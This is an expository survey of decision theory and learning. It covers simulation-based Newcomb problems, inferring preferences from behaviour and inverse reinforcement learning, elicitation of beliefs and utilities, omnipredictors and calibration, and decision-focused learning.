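With a less accurate predictor, Newcomb's problem takes the same form as Sleeping Beauty. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, she fills the closed box at random. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. She is then right 75% of the time. The agent makes one decision if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, so a thirder assigns probability 1/3 to being in the simulation, and a halfer assigns it 1/4.

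A causal thirder and a causal halfer both take one box at the usual stakes. If the closed box can contain only 2,500, the thirder still gains from taking one box, by 1/3 × 2,500 − 2/3 × 1,000 = 167, while the halfer loses 125. In advance, the policy of taking one box is worth 1,875 and that of taking both 1,625, so a causal agent with the thirder's beliefs again follows the better policy.

Cooper and colleagues extend this method to problems that involve no simulations. In one, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to decide twice without remembering the first time. The more likely Dorothea is to cooperate, the more likely she thinks Theodora is to do so, but the relationship is nonlinear. Dorothea can reproduce it by imagining that at each decision Theodora runs three simulations of her, then with probability 5/6 does what most of them do and with probability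 1/6 does the opposite. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea should give probability 6/7 to being a simulation.

This probability looks more like an adjustment to the decision rule than a belief about the world. Dorothea could also imagine that Theodora runs a fourth simulation each time and ignores it. That would change the probability of being a simulation to 8/9 but leave the acceptable policies the same. Cooper and colleagues do require that beliefs about who one is don't depend on utilities, which keeps them separate from the value model. They also show that if a tiny change in the agent's policy can cause a sudden jump in someone else's behaviour, then in some problems no reasonable beliefs of this kind make causal theory compatible with the best policy.

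### Probabilities for one's own acts

A model that includes the chooser seems to need probabilities for what the chooser will do. In Jeffrey's theory, acts are propositions and have probabilities like any other proposition. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision model should contain no such probabilities, and Isaac Levi held that choosers cannot predict their own choice while they are still deliberating about it.

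One of their arguments concerns bets. Suppose you are choosing between tea, worth 5 to you, and coffee, worth 4. Someone offers you a ticket that pays 10 if you have coffee. You would pay up to 9 for it, because you could then have coffee and collect the 10. You would also pay up to 10 for a ticket that pays 10 if you have tea. Dividing these prices by the payout of 10 would give probabilities of 0.9 for coffee and 1 for tea, which add up to 1.9. The prices reflect how much you like the drinks and your power to choose between them, not how likely you are to choose each one.

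Włodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek reply that this is a problem with using bets to measure belief. A friend who has seen you choose tea on 19 of the last 20 mornings can expect you to choose it today, and you know at least as much about your habits as your friend does. Meacham and Weisberg's objections to identifying beliefs with whatever fits someone's preferences support this reply.

Levi also argued that agents can't treat an option as open if they are already sure they won't choose it. If they know which option is best and are certain they will choose rationally, they have nothing left to decide. Joyce replied in 2002 that deciding to do something can itself give agents good reason to believe they will do it, so the belief needn't come before the decision and make deciding pointless.

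An agent's certainty about what it will do creates a technical problem for evidential theory. An ordinary conditional probability divides by the probability of the act, so it is undefined for an act that the agent is sure it won't perform. Joyce solves this with a more general kind of conditional probability, which can be defined even when the condition has probability zero. This allows someone who has irrevocably decided to take both of Newcomb's boxes to judge that taking only one would have been better news.

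The decision rule and the probability model are easier to separate if Spohn and Levi are right that the model leaves out the agent's choice and the rule supplies it. If their critics are right, the model can include a forecast of the rule's output, so an engineer who changes the rule may have to change the forecast too.

In causal decision theory, the best choice can depend on the agent's forecast of its own choice. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts with 99% accuracy whether you will go to Damascus or Aleppo, and waits in the predicted city. If you think you have an 80% chance of going to Aleppo, the probability that Death is there is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794, so causal theory recommends Damascus. But once you expect to go to Damascus, it recommends Aleppo. Cooper and colleagues use a version of causal theory that accepts a policy only if it is best assuming the agent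 follows it. The only such policy here is to go to each city with probability 1/2.

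## Whether an observer can recover beliefs, values and rule from behaviour

Someone who takes both of Newcomb's boxes might be using causal supposition or maximin. An observer considering only a few such rules can look for situations in which they lead to different choices. It is harder to say what an observer could learn without assuming any rule. This matters for inverse reinforcement learning, in which engineers try to get machines to learn what people want by watching them.

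### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R assigns a number from −1 to 1 to every action in every state, where a state is the situation the person is in. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what the person does in each state. The planner contains the person's decision rule as well as their beliefs, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if p(R) is that policy.

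Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so further observation would add nothing. They prove that even then, every reward function is compatible with every policy, given some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and return the policy in question.

Suppose a man drinks at parties but not at home. There are two states and two actions, and at least five explanations:

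| Planner | Reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns his actual policy for any reward | 0 for everything | He wants nothing |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for abstaining at home and for drinking at parties, otherwise 0 | He wants to do exactly what he does |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for abstaining at home and for drinking at parties, otherwise 0 | He dislikes everything he does |
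| Picks the highest reward at home and the lowest at parties | 1 for abstaining, 0 for drinking | He wants to stay sober but gives in at parties |
| Picks the lowest reward at home and the highest at parties | −1 for abstaining, 0 for drinking | He wants to drink but is too inhibited at home |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations degenerate, and show how to construct them for any policy.

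A machine that tries to help this man could therefore do badly. Its regret is the most reward it could have obtained for him minus the reward it does obtain. Suppose it chooses for him once at home and once at a party. If it chooses without randomising, he might value the action it picks at −1 and the other at 1 in both places, for a regret of 4. Tossing a coin each time limits the expected regret to 2, and no other strategy guarantees less. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that, for any policy, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

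### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data does not rule out degenerate explanations, such as that a man dislikes everything he does. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs its planner and reward. A short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns any compatible explanation into the policy, so no compatible explanation can be much simpler than the policy. A few short instructions also turn the policy into any of the degenerate explanations. For the greedy one, they are "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then pick the highest". The degenerate explanations are therefore among the simplest that fit the data.

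Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. We can put a minus sign in front of any reward function and have the planner reverse the sign again before using it. The man who wants to stay sober can then be described as wanting to drink, with the same behaviour and a description only two minus signs longer.

Some of these claims are more secure than others. It is a theorem that every reward function fits every policy and that the degenerate explanations are compatible. Armstrong and Mindermann call their first statements about simplicity "semi-formal" because a program's length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could give the true explanation a one-character name. They then prove precise versions for any language in which the conversions add at most a constant c to a program's length, but they leave to intuition how small c must be for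 a language to count as reasonable.

The claim that the true explanation of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones is only a conjecture. The argument for it is that a full account of human bias would have to include a great deal. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

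The result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it seems the more damaging of the two. A standard preference for simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so even two minus signs make it slightly less probable. This helps only if the true explanation is the one without the extra signs, and nothing in the man's behaviour shows that it is.

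### Assumptions and evidence from elsewhere

The observer can't learn what the man wants just by asking him, because his policy already includes what he would say if asked, and some planners would make him say the opposite of what he wants. To learn from his answer, the observer must assume that people usually tell the truth about their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about the reward or the planner that can't be derived from observation alone. They note that people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, and conclude that people must share some normative assumptions.

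Another reply is to look at how a person makes decisions as well as what they do. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but he is betting confidently. She calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that she probably will. Her call is consistent with either of these exactly opposite reward functions, but the programs that would produce it are different. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5.

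Reading Alice's program would reveal her beliefs, values and rule only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. A human brain has no such labels. Still, the example shows that the theorem applies to an observer who sees only the policy.

In practice, researchers usually assume a decision rule. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) review work in economics and machine learning that infers preferences by assuming that people maximise expected reward, apart from some randomness. The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate which routes travellers prefer, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. This is good evidence that the assumption can be useful, but weaker evidence that the estimates capture what travellers value, because a recommendation can succeed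 by predicting which routes people like without identifying why they like them.

### When the assumed rule is slightly wrong

No assumed rule will describe people perfectly, so it matters how much a small mistake distorts the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied three common assumptions. One is that people always choose optimally. Another is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to

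e^(β × Q)

where Q is the expected total reward from taking the action and then acting optimally, and a higher β means less randomness. The third, called maximal causal entropy, has people trade off reward against keeping their behaviour random.

A mistake about β is harmless. Suppose one action is better than another by 1 and the person's β is 2. They choose the better action 88% of the time. An observer who assumes that β is 1 will infer a difference of 2. The observer will double every other difference too, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same fact about a wrong noise level, and also proves that if an expert is slightly mistaken about the goal, the inferred reward works about as well in new environments as the expert's own. (The scale would matter if a machine had to weigh one person's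 wishes against another's.)

Skalse and Abate proved that if an observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, any other mistake about how the person chooses can make the observer rank some policies wrongly. If the observer only wants to know which policies are best, the assumption works as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. If the observer instead assumes optimal choice, any mistake in that assumption can lead to wrong conclusions. Systematic errors are worse than random ones, as the example of the man who drinks at parties shows. If he wants to stay sober but usually gives in, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that he wants to drink at parties, and more observations will only make the observer more confident.

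Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount rate, which measures how much less people value later rewards, need not lead to a nearly correct inferred reward. In 2022, they had expected that it would. They measure the error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that it ranks all policies the same way as the true reward. Even a tiny mistake about the discount rate can produce an error of at least 0.5, which they consider very large.

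For example, suppose a woman values a prize today at 949 and a prize next year at 1,000, and multiplies next year's rewards by 0.95. Waiting is worth 950 to her, so she prefers it by 1. An observer knows that she values the later prize at 1,000, and can tell from how often she waits that she prefers waiting by 1. But the observer thinks she multiplies by 0.96, so infers that today's prize is worth 959 to her. If a machine later uses this value with the correct multiplier of 0.95, it will recommend today's prize, because 959 is more than 950. With bigger prizes, the mistake would be bigger.

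Mistakes about beliefs can have the same effect. Large rewards for different consequences may cancel out under the person's own probabilities but not under those the observer attributes to them. Skalse and Abate prove that the error can again reach 0.5, however close the two sets of probabilities are.

They also prove that tiny changes in behaviour can correspond to very different rewards. This seems less worrying. Two people who choose tea 50.1% and 49.9% of the time may have opposite preferences, but a mistake about such a weak preference would do either of them little harm.

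These are all worst-case results, which allow the reward function to be almost anything. Skalse and Abate note that an observer who could rule out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem. For example, a wrong discount rate does no harm if the person cares about only one event. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) obtains a more favourable result for a learner that scores whole sequences of events by adding up their features. Its bound on the reward error depends on mistakes about beliefs only through their average size over the sequence.

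### Measuring one part at a time

Besides observing behaviour, experimenters can design choices in which beliefs, values or the decision rule cancels out or stays fixed while they measure one of the others.

Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, considers people who follow Buchak's risk-weighted rule with an unknown risk function r. Bob values money in proportion to its amount and believes that a coin is fair, but he will pay only 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it lands heads. Ramsey's method would put his probability for heads at 0.1, when it is 0.5. The 0.1 is r(P(heads)), which depends on both his belief and his caution.

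Neth separates Bob's probabilities from his risk function r by extending Ramsey's test for equally likely events, which works however cautious Bob is. If Bob doesn't mind which of ten lottery tickets wins the prize, he must give each ticket a probability of 0.1, and any three tickets together a probability of 0.3. The price in dollars he will pay for a $1 bet on those three tickets is then r(0.3), and we can find the rest of the function with lotteries of other sizes. If he later pays 10 cents for a $1 bet on rain, the same as he pays for a $1 bet that a fair coin lands heads, his probability for rain is 0.5.

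The method assumes that r always increases with probability, so, like Ramsey's own test, it fails for people who follow maximin. But an observer can sometimes tell from the answers that a person doesn't follow Buchak's rule. If someone does follow it, the shares of lottery tickets that match an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Someone who uses maxmin expected utility and thinks that Ellsberg's urn contains 10 to 50 black balls would match black with 11% of the tickets and "not black" with only 44%.

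Neth also assumes that we already know the person's utilities, and that these don't depend on the state. Wakker and Deneffe (1996) proposed a way of measuring utilities that works even if probabilities are unknown or the person distorts them. Suppose someone is indifferent within each of these pairs of bets:

| | If it rains | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | £130 | £10 |
| | £100 | £20 |
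| Pair 2 | £170 | £10 |
| | £130 | £20 |

Let w be the weight the person gives to rain. Then

w × (u(130) − u(100)) = (1 − w) × (u(20) − u(10)) = w × (u(170) − u(130))

The weight cancels, so going from £100 to £130 is worth as much to this person as going from £130 to £170. *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions* (2000) describes an experiment that first measured people's utilities and then the weights they gave to probabilities. By combining this procedure with Neth's method, an observer can recover a person's beliefs, values and rule if the rule has Buchak's general form.

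Scoring rules, which pay people according to the accuracy of their forecasts, are a more common way to measure belief. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, by Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler (reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999), studies how utilities affect such measurements. An expert who maximises expected utility reports their true probability if their utility is proportional to money, but may not otherwise. For example, suppose an expert who reports a probability q for rain receives £(1 − (1 − q)²) if it rains and £(1 − q²) if it doesn't. If their true probability is 0.8 and their utility is the logarithm of the payment, their best report is about 0.70.

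Matching a bet on rain with a lottery ticket avoids this problem, but only if the expert has nothing else at stake. Suppose a farmer thinks that rain has a probability of 0.5, and will have £20,000 if it rains and £10,000 if it doesn't. If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, an extra £10,000 is worth less to her when it rains. She will be indifferent between winning £10,000 if it rains and winning it with a 37% chance in a lottery. An observer who didn't know about her crops would conclude that she thinks rain is unlikely. Kadane and Winkler found that small payments make scoring rules accurate for experts with no other stakes, but for this farmer the matching chance falls further from 50%, towards 33%, as the prize shrinks.

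Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, gave 140 people belief tasks and ordinary lotteries, then used the risk attitudes shown in the lotteries to adjust the reported beliefs. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a similar design to teach robots. A person who lets a robot's arm pass over a laptop may not care about the laptop or may not have been thinking about it. The researchers therefore collect new demonstrations after telling people which features to attend to. Their model lets attention differ between the two sets of demonstrations but assumes the reward is the same.

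These methods are the best available answer to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, though they do not refute it. Each assumes that some part stays the same from one task to the next. That is a normative assumption, but a much weaker one than assuming that people always maximise expected utility.

### Describing people with a small set of rules

We could also fix the values and ask which rules fit. In *How Many Mechanisms?*, Seror (2026) assumes that people want more money and tries to explain their choices between pairs of lotteries with eight simple rules. Three of them compare the lotteries' worst, best or most likely payoffs. The salience rule uses the payoffs that differ most strikingly, the regret rule minimises the largest gain one could miss, and the disappointment rule avoids lotteries whose worst payoff is far below their most likely one. Of the last two rules, one always chooses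 the left option and the other always chooses the right.

Seror assigns each choice to one rule that would have produced it, making the assignments as concentrated as possible. The concentration index is the sum of the squared shares of choices assigned to each rule, so it equals 1 if a single rule explains every choice. Two rules, "always choose left" and "always choose right", can together explain any set of choices, which sets a floor for the index. For someone who chooses the left option 60% of the time, the floor is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The index is therefore informative only to the extent that it exceeds this floor.

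Seror tested whether a conventional model would produce the same concentration. He fitted each person's choices with cumulative prospect theory, in which people can distort both payoffs and probabilities, and then simulated 500 sets of choices per person from the fitted model.

| Dataset | People | Choices per person | Average index | Average excess over floor | People more concentrated than the model predicts (5% level) |
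|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC18 | 686 | 400–560 | 0.545 | 0.028 | 61.5% |
| CPC15 | 279 | 440–1,660 | 0.525 | 0.006 | 52% |
| BBS | 139 | 70 | 0.597 | 0.015 | 14% |

In CPC18, the salience rule alone accounts for about 40% of the excess. The share rises to 71% when the most-likely-payoff rule is added, to 82% when regret is also included, and to 90% with the best-payoff rule as well. No one's choices fit a single rule throughout.

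The evidence for a few simple rules is real but modest. The excess is small, and about half of the people in CPC18 show almost none. When Seror's simulations also varied which problems people faced, the share who were more concentrated than the model predicts fell from 61.5% to 22.7%. He also stresses that a rule can fit someone's choices without being the rule they use. (A companion paper, *A Random Rule Model* (2026), goes further and models people as drawing a rule at random for each choice, with probabilities that depend on the options.)

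The BBS data show that rules are hard to tell from values even in a well-controlled experiment. Seror compared the choices in these data with a model in which each person judges payoffs as gains or losses from their own reference point. Only 1.4% of people were more concentrated than this model predicts, so apparent switching between several simple rules could also be one rule applied to unusual values.

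## Whether one learned predictor can serve every decision rule

An observer who can't tell a person's values from their decision rule may still be able to help them choose. Weather forecasters, for example, give everyone the same probability of rain without asking what their listeners want or how they make decisions. Separability in sense 3 means that this works in general, so that a model built without knowledge of the decision rule can serve any rule.

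Machine-learning researchers have studied a version of this question in which each user has a loss function, which rates how bad each combination of action and outcome is, and wants to minimize expected loss. This is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, with loss as negative utility, so most of their results are about users who have different values but the same decision rule.

A perfect model can serve all of these users. Suppose p is the true probability that a patient has an infection. The user chooses the action t that minimises

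p × loss(infected, t) + (1 − p) × loss(healthy, t)

If missing an infection is as bad as isolating a healthy person, a hospital should isolate patients whose probability of infection, p, is at least 1/2. If missing an infection is 49 times as bad, perhaps because the patient works in a nursing home, the threshold falls to 1/50. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) calls this step of turning p into a decision post-processing. It requires only p and the loss function, so a hospital could keep its old predictor when a new treatment changes the losses. But learning the true probability for every patient is impossible in general, so the practical question is how well an imperfect predictor can serve different loss functions.

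### A good model for one loss can be useless for another

Suppose an outcome is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise equally likely to be anywhere from 0.8 to 1. Predicting the mean, which is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, minimises expected squared error. (The example comes from Gopalan and colleagues, who print the mean as 0.45.) To minimise expected absolute error, the best prediction is the median, about 0.83, because the outcome is below that value half the time.

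The mean, 0.54, and the median, 0.83, cannot be calculated from each other. An outcome that is always 0.54 has the same mean but a median of 0.54, and an outcome that is always 0.83 has the same median but a mean of 0.83. A predictor trained on the loss for one of these numbers therefore doesn't provide the information that a user with the other loss needs.

When there are only two possible outcomes, the mean is the probability of one of them, so it contains the whole distribution. Simple models can still fail to serve every decision rule. Suppose doctors have two test results for each patient, x₁ and x₂, both between 0.1 and 1, and the probability of illness is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). They use a straight line to decide whom to treat. If missing an illness is as bad as a false alarm, the best line is x₂ = x₁. If it is four times as bad, they should treat anyone whose probability of illness is at least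 0.2, and the best line is x₂ = 4x₁.

The score x₁ − x₂ works for the first line but not for the second. Patients with results of (0.1, 0.5) and (0.6, 1) both score −0.4, but their probabilities of illness are 17% and 37.5%. Only the second patient needs treatment under the new costs, and no adjustment of the score can separate the two.

### Omnipredictors

Gopalan and colleagues define an omnipredictor as a predictor that does well on every loss in some class L, compared with every rival in some class C. A rival is a function c that selects an action directly from the data about a case. The predictor f is an omnipredictor with error δ if, for every loss in L, there is a post-processing function k such that

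expected loss of k(f(x)) ≤ lowest expected loss of any c in C + δ

The best rival can differ for each loss, but f must stay the same. The definition doesn't require f to be close to the true probabilities, so if all the rivals are poor, an omnipredictor can be poor too.

Gopalan and colleagues build omnipredictors using an idea from research on fairness. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, the event happens in 30% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 30%. This is a weak requirement, because someone who forecasts the average rate of rain every day is calibrated. In 2018 Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration, which requires predictions to also be calibrated within many overlapping groups of people. In Gopalan and colleagues' version, the predictor sorts cases into sets and predicts the set's average outcome for every case in it. It is multicalibrated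 if, for every rival c, the covariance between the rival's action c(x) and the outcome is close to zero within each set. Among cases with the same prediction, a rival's actions are then about the same on average for the sick and the healthy.

The proof that this gives an omnipredictor for convex losses has three steps. Suppose a set of patients all have a prediction of 0.3, and a rival predictor assigns 0.2 to half of them and 0.6 to the other half, regardless of who is ill. The rival's expected squared error is 0.26.

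1. Replace the rival's actions with their average among the ill patients and their average among the healthy ones. Averaging can't increase the expected loss if the loss is convex.
2. Because the covariance is close to zero, these two averages are almost equal. (In the example, both are 0.4.) The rival therefore does little or no better than a single action for everyone, which here has an expected squared error of 0.22.
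3. The best single action is the one that post-processing selects for a probability of 0.3. For squared error this is 0.3 itself, with an expected error of 0.21.

The argument doesn't depend on the details of the loss, so the same predictions work for every convex loss that doesn't change too abruptly. Learning a predictor that makes them requires only a weak learning algorithm. If some rival in C labels the data reasonably well, the algorithm must find one in C that does at least somewhat better than guessing.

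### Limits, and which of them remain

Multicalibration is less useful if the loss isn't convex. Suppose again that 30% of patients are ill, but that a rival model assigns 0.4 to every healthy patient and either 0.2 or 0.6, equally often, to the ill ones. The average is 0.4 in both groups, so the rival's numbers have zero covariance with illness, and a predictor that gives everyone 0.3 passes the test. If doctors treat only patients to whom the rival assigns more than 0.5, they treat half of the ill patients and no healthy ones. Their decisions are wrong for 15% of patients, whereas decisions based on the constant prediction are wrong for at least 30%.

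We can describe this failure as the result of a non-convex loss, which jumps when the action passes 0.5. We can also describe it with a convex loss and a comparison class that now includes the function "1 if c is above 0.5, otherwise 0". Gopalan and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor can fail in both cases, though it can still perform about as well as simple weighted sums of the original functions in the class.

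The predictor may also have to be more complex than the functions it is compared with. In the example with two test results, no linear function in C is best for all costs, so the omnipredictor can't be one of them.

Later work has removed some of these limits. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, cover a much larger class of losses, including non-convex ones that don't jump. They build on a different proof, which compares real outcomes with imaginary ones drawn from the predictions. If the prediction is 0.3, the imaginary patient is ill with probability 0.3. The predictor must meet two conditions:

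- Every rival has nearly the same expected loss on real and imaginary outcomes.
- The post-processed predictor also has nearly the same expected loss on both.

The predictions are the true probabilities for the imaginary outcomes, so no rival can beat the post-processed predictor on those outcomes. If each condition holds to within ε, no rival can beat it by more than 2ε on real outcomes.

This approach also needs much less data. Okoroafor and colleagues report that, for error ε, an earlier method needed a number of examples proportional to 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data. Their own method needs close to the 1/ε² required to learn to minimise a single loss, so leaving the choice of loss until later requires almost no extra data.

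The builder still has to know something about the users, because the first condition tests combinations of losses and rivals. In the doctors' example, the test would check whether being above the 0.5 threshold is related to illness, and the constant prediction would fail. The results also cover only outcomes with two possible values, and the method that learns from a fixed dataset produces a predictor that partly randomises its answers. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) uses a similar approach for predictors that don't randomise.

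### When users can trust a forecast

Omnipredictors have to compete with rivals that use all the data about each case. Many users see only the forecast and want to know whether to take it at face value. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees that perfect calibration gives such users, whatever their loss function. They get no surprises, because their average loss is what the forecasts implied, and no regrets, because no other way of responding to the same forecasts would have done better on average.

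Neither guarantee means that the forecasts are informative. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) illustrates this with two calibrated predictors, only one of which gives the user any information about the case at hand.

Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, and small calibration errors can lead to bad decisions. Suppose it always rains on days with a forecast of 49% and never rains on days with a forecast of 51%, and the two kinds of day are equally common. Changing every forecast to 50% would make them perfectly calibrated, so by some measures they are already very close to calibrated. But someone who carries an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% is wrong every day. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) shows that smooth calibration, which is one of these measures, can't replace perfect calibration in the no-regret guarantee.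 It suggests adding noise to forecasts before acting on them. In this example, enough noise would make the umbrella carrier wrong only about half the time.

A more direct measure is the most that any user could gain by responding to the forecasts differently. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues show that no finite amount of data is enough to estimate this if users can adjust the forecasts however they like. Estimation becomes manageable if adjustments must preserve order, so that a higher forecast never ends up below a lower one. A standard method then produces a single set of adjusted forecasts that serves every user nearly as well as the best order-preserving adjustment for that user. It merges neighbouring forecasts whose observed frequencies are in the wrong order. For example, if events forecast at 49% happened more often than events forecast at 51%, it could change both forecasts to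 50%. Swapping the two forecasts would help the user more, but it would not preserve their order.

### Training the predictor through the decision

An engineer who already knows the decision can take the opposite approach. Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas proposed judging a predictor of costs by

decision loss = true cost of the option it leads to − true cost of the best option

Suppose two routes take 10 and 12 minutes. Predictions of 2 and 3 minutes are badly wrong, but the driver still takes the faster route, so the decision loss is 0. Predictions of 11.5 and 11 minutes are much closer, but they lead the driver to take the slower route, for a decision loss of 2 minutes. Decision-focused learning trains a predictor to reduce this loss. The usual alternative is two-stage training, which first makes the predictions as accurate as possible and then uses them to choose.

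Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives an example in which a more accurate predictor leads to worse decisions. Drivers choose between a route with a fixed cost of 1 and a route whose cost depends on conditions x, such as the weather. The relationship between x and that cost is curved, but an engineer fits a straight line to it. Drivers who rely on the line with the smallest squared error switch routes at about x = 4, when they should switch at about x = 1. A different line fits the data much less well but puts the switch in the right place. Accuracy far from the switching point doesn't help these drivers, because the choice of route is obvious there.

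Decision loss is hard to train on directly because small changes in a prediction usually don't change the chosen route. The loss then stays the same, which gives the training algorithm no direction for adjusting the prediction. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore use a convex substitute called SPO+.

Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, compared these methods on made-up data, using a linear model to predict the costs of 40 road segments in a grid. They varied how far the true costs were from linear. With 1,600 training examples, the average excess cost over the best possible routes was:

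| Degree of the true cost formula | Two-stage | SPO+ | Wan and Liu's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 15.53% | 15.63% | 15.62% |
| 2 | 10.61% | 10.63% | 10.63% |
| 4 | 8.79% | 7.64% | 8.03% |
| 6 | 12.78% | 7.99% | 9.76% |
| 8 | 21.62% | 10.33% | 14.55% |

Two-stage training is as good as SPO+ when a linear model is right or nearly right, and it takes about 12 seconds, compared with more than 16 minutes for SPO+. When the linear model is badly wrong, SPO+ halves the excess cost. The gap is smaller in a second task, packing the most valuable items into a bag with two capacity limits. With 800 examples, two-stage training loses 11.15% of the possible value and SPO+ loses 11.53% when the linear model is right. When the true relationship is a degree-4 polynomial, they lose 6.50% and 5.72%, respectively.

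Theoretical work finds the same pattern. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-driven Optimization* (2025) proves that decision-focused training is less likely than two-stage training to produce large regrets if the model is sufficiently wrong, but more likely to if the model is nearly right. Decision loss ignores much of the information in the data, which helps when a model can't fit everything but wastes evidence when it can. According to *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025), if the model is very wrong compared with the noise in the data, an even better approach is to use no model and choose the decision that would have performed best on average in past data.

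So the case for training through the decision depends on the model's limitations, and doesn't show that an accurate model would fail to serve the decision. In Liu's setting, where costs add up and the available options are known, the mean cost of each segment is enough to choose the best route. Other problems need more than the mean. If a shop pays 1 for each newspaper and loses 4 for each customer it turns away, it should order enough to meet demand on 75% of days. The shop can't work out how many papers that is from average demand alone, even if it forecasts the average perfectly.

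Wan and Liu's method is a compromise between the two approaches. It assumes the user wants to minimise a total cost, but makes no assumption about which options they have. Multiplying every cost by the same positive number never changes which route has the lowest total, so the method learns only the costs' relative sizes and gives more weight to cases with higher costs. The same predictor can then serve drivers on different road networks built from the same segments. But it can't be used to decide whether a trip is worth making, because it doesn't distinguish costs of 3 and 4 minutes from costs of 30 and 40.

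### Reusing a predictor for a different decision

A predictor trained for one decision may make errors that don't affect that decision but would affect another. *Geometric Identification in Predict-Then-Optimize Learning* (Xu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone chooses a quantity between −1/2 and 1/2 and pays a cost for each unit. The cost is always between 1 and 2, with a mean of 1.5, so the best choice is always −1/2. Every prediction of 1 or more minimises the expected SPO+ loss, so training might produce 1.5, 1 or 1,000. Someone who used a prediction of 1 to decide whether to pay the cost for a benefit worth 1.2 would wrongly pay, because the mean cost is 1.5.

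Xu and colleagues prove that when costs are distributed symmetrically around their mean, SPO+ identifies the mean (or as much of it as could affect the decision) if and only if any shift in the costs would sometimes change the best option. Costs between 1 and 2 fail this test, because raising them never changes the choice. If costs ranged evenly from −1 to 4, the mean would still be 1.5, but some costs would be close enough to zero for any shift to change the choice, so SPO+ would identify the mean.

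The evidence from real data is mixed. In an investment problem with a loosened limit, predictors did about equally well, even though some had prediction errors seven times as large as others. In a recommendation task, a linear SPO+ model did best for every number of recommendations tested. In an energy-storage task, SPO+ did best only when the problem changed the most. Reusing a predictor is risky in theory, but these tests don't show that it usually leads to poor decisions.

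Users may accept the risk if they care about only one decision. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026) describes SAHELI, a maternal health project that tries to keep mothers listening to health information. Its predictor estimates how each mother's listening will change, and a formula turns these estimates into priorities. The decision-focused version trains the predictor to increase the estimated amount of listening that results from these priorities, and the training signal passes through the formula. If the project changed the formula, it would have good reason to retrain the predictor.

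### Models that keep only what planning needs

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which machines learn to act from rewards, use a similar idea for decisions that unfold over many steps. A planner values an action by the reward it brings now plus the expected value of the state that follows:

value of action a = expected reward + γ × sum over next states s of P(s | a) × V(s)

Here γ is a discount on later rewards and V(s) is the value of being in state s. The planner uses the probabilities only to calculate this sum. In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues therefore called a model value-equivalent to the real environment if both give the same result for every policy and every value function in a chosen set. DeepMind's program MuZero, which learned Go, chess and video games, uses a model of this general kind. The model learns to predict rewards, values and good moves without having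 to predict what the board or screen will look like.

The larger the chosen set of policies and value functions, the fewer models qualify. If the set contains every policy and every value function, a model has to reproduce the real expected rewards and probabilities. A small set lets the model leave out much of this information, which helps a machine with limited memory.

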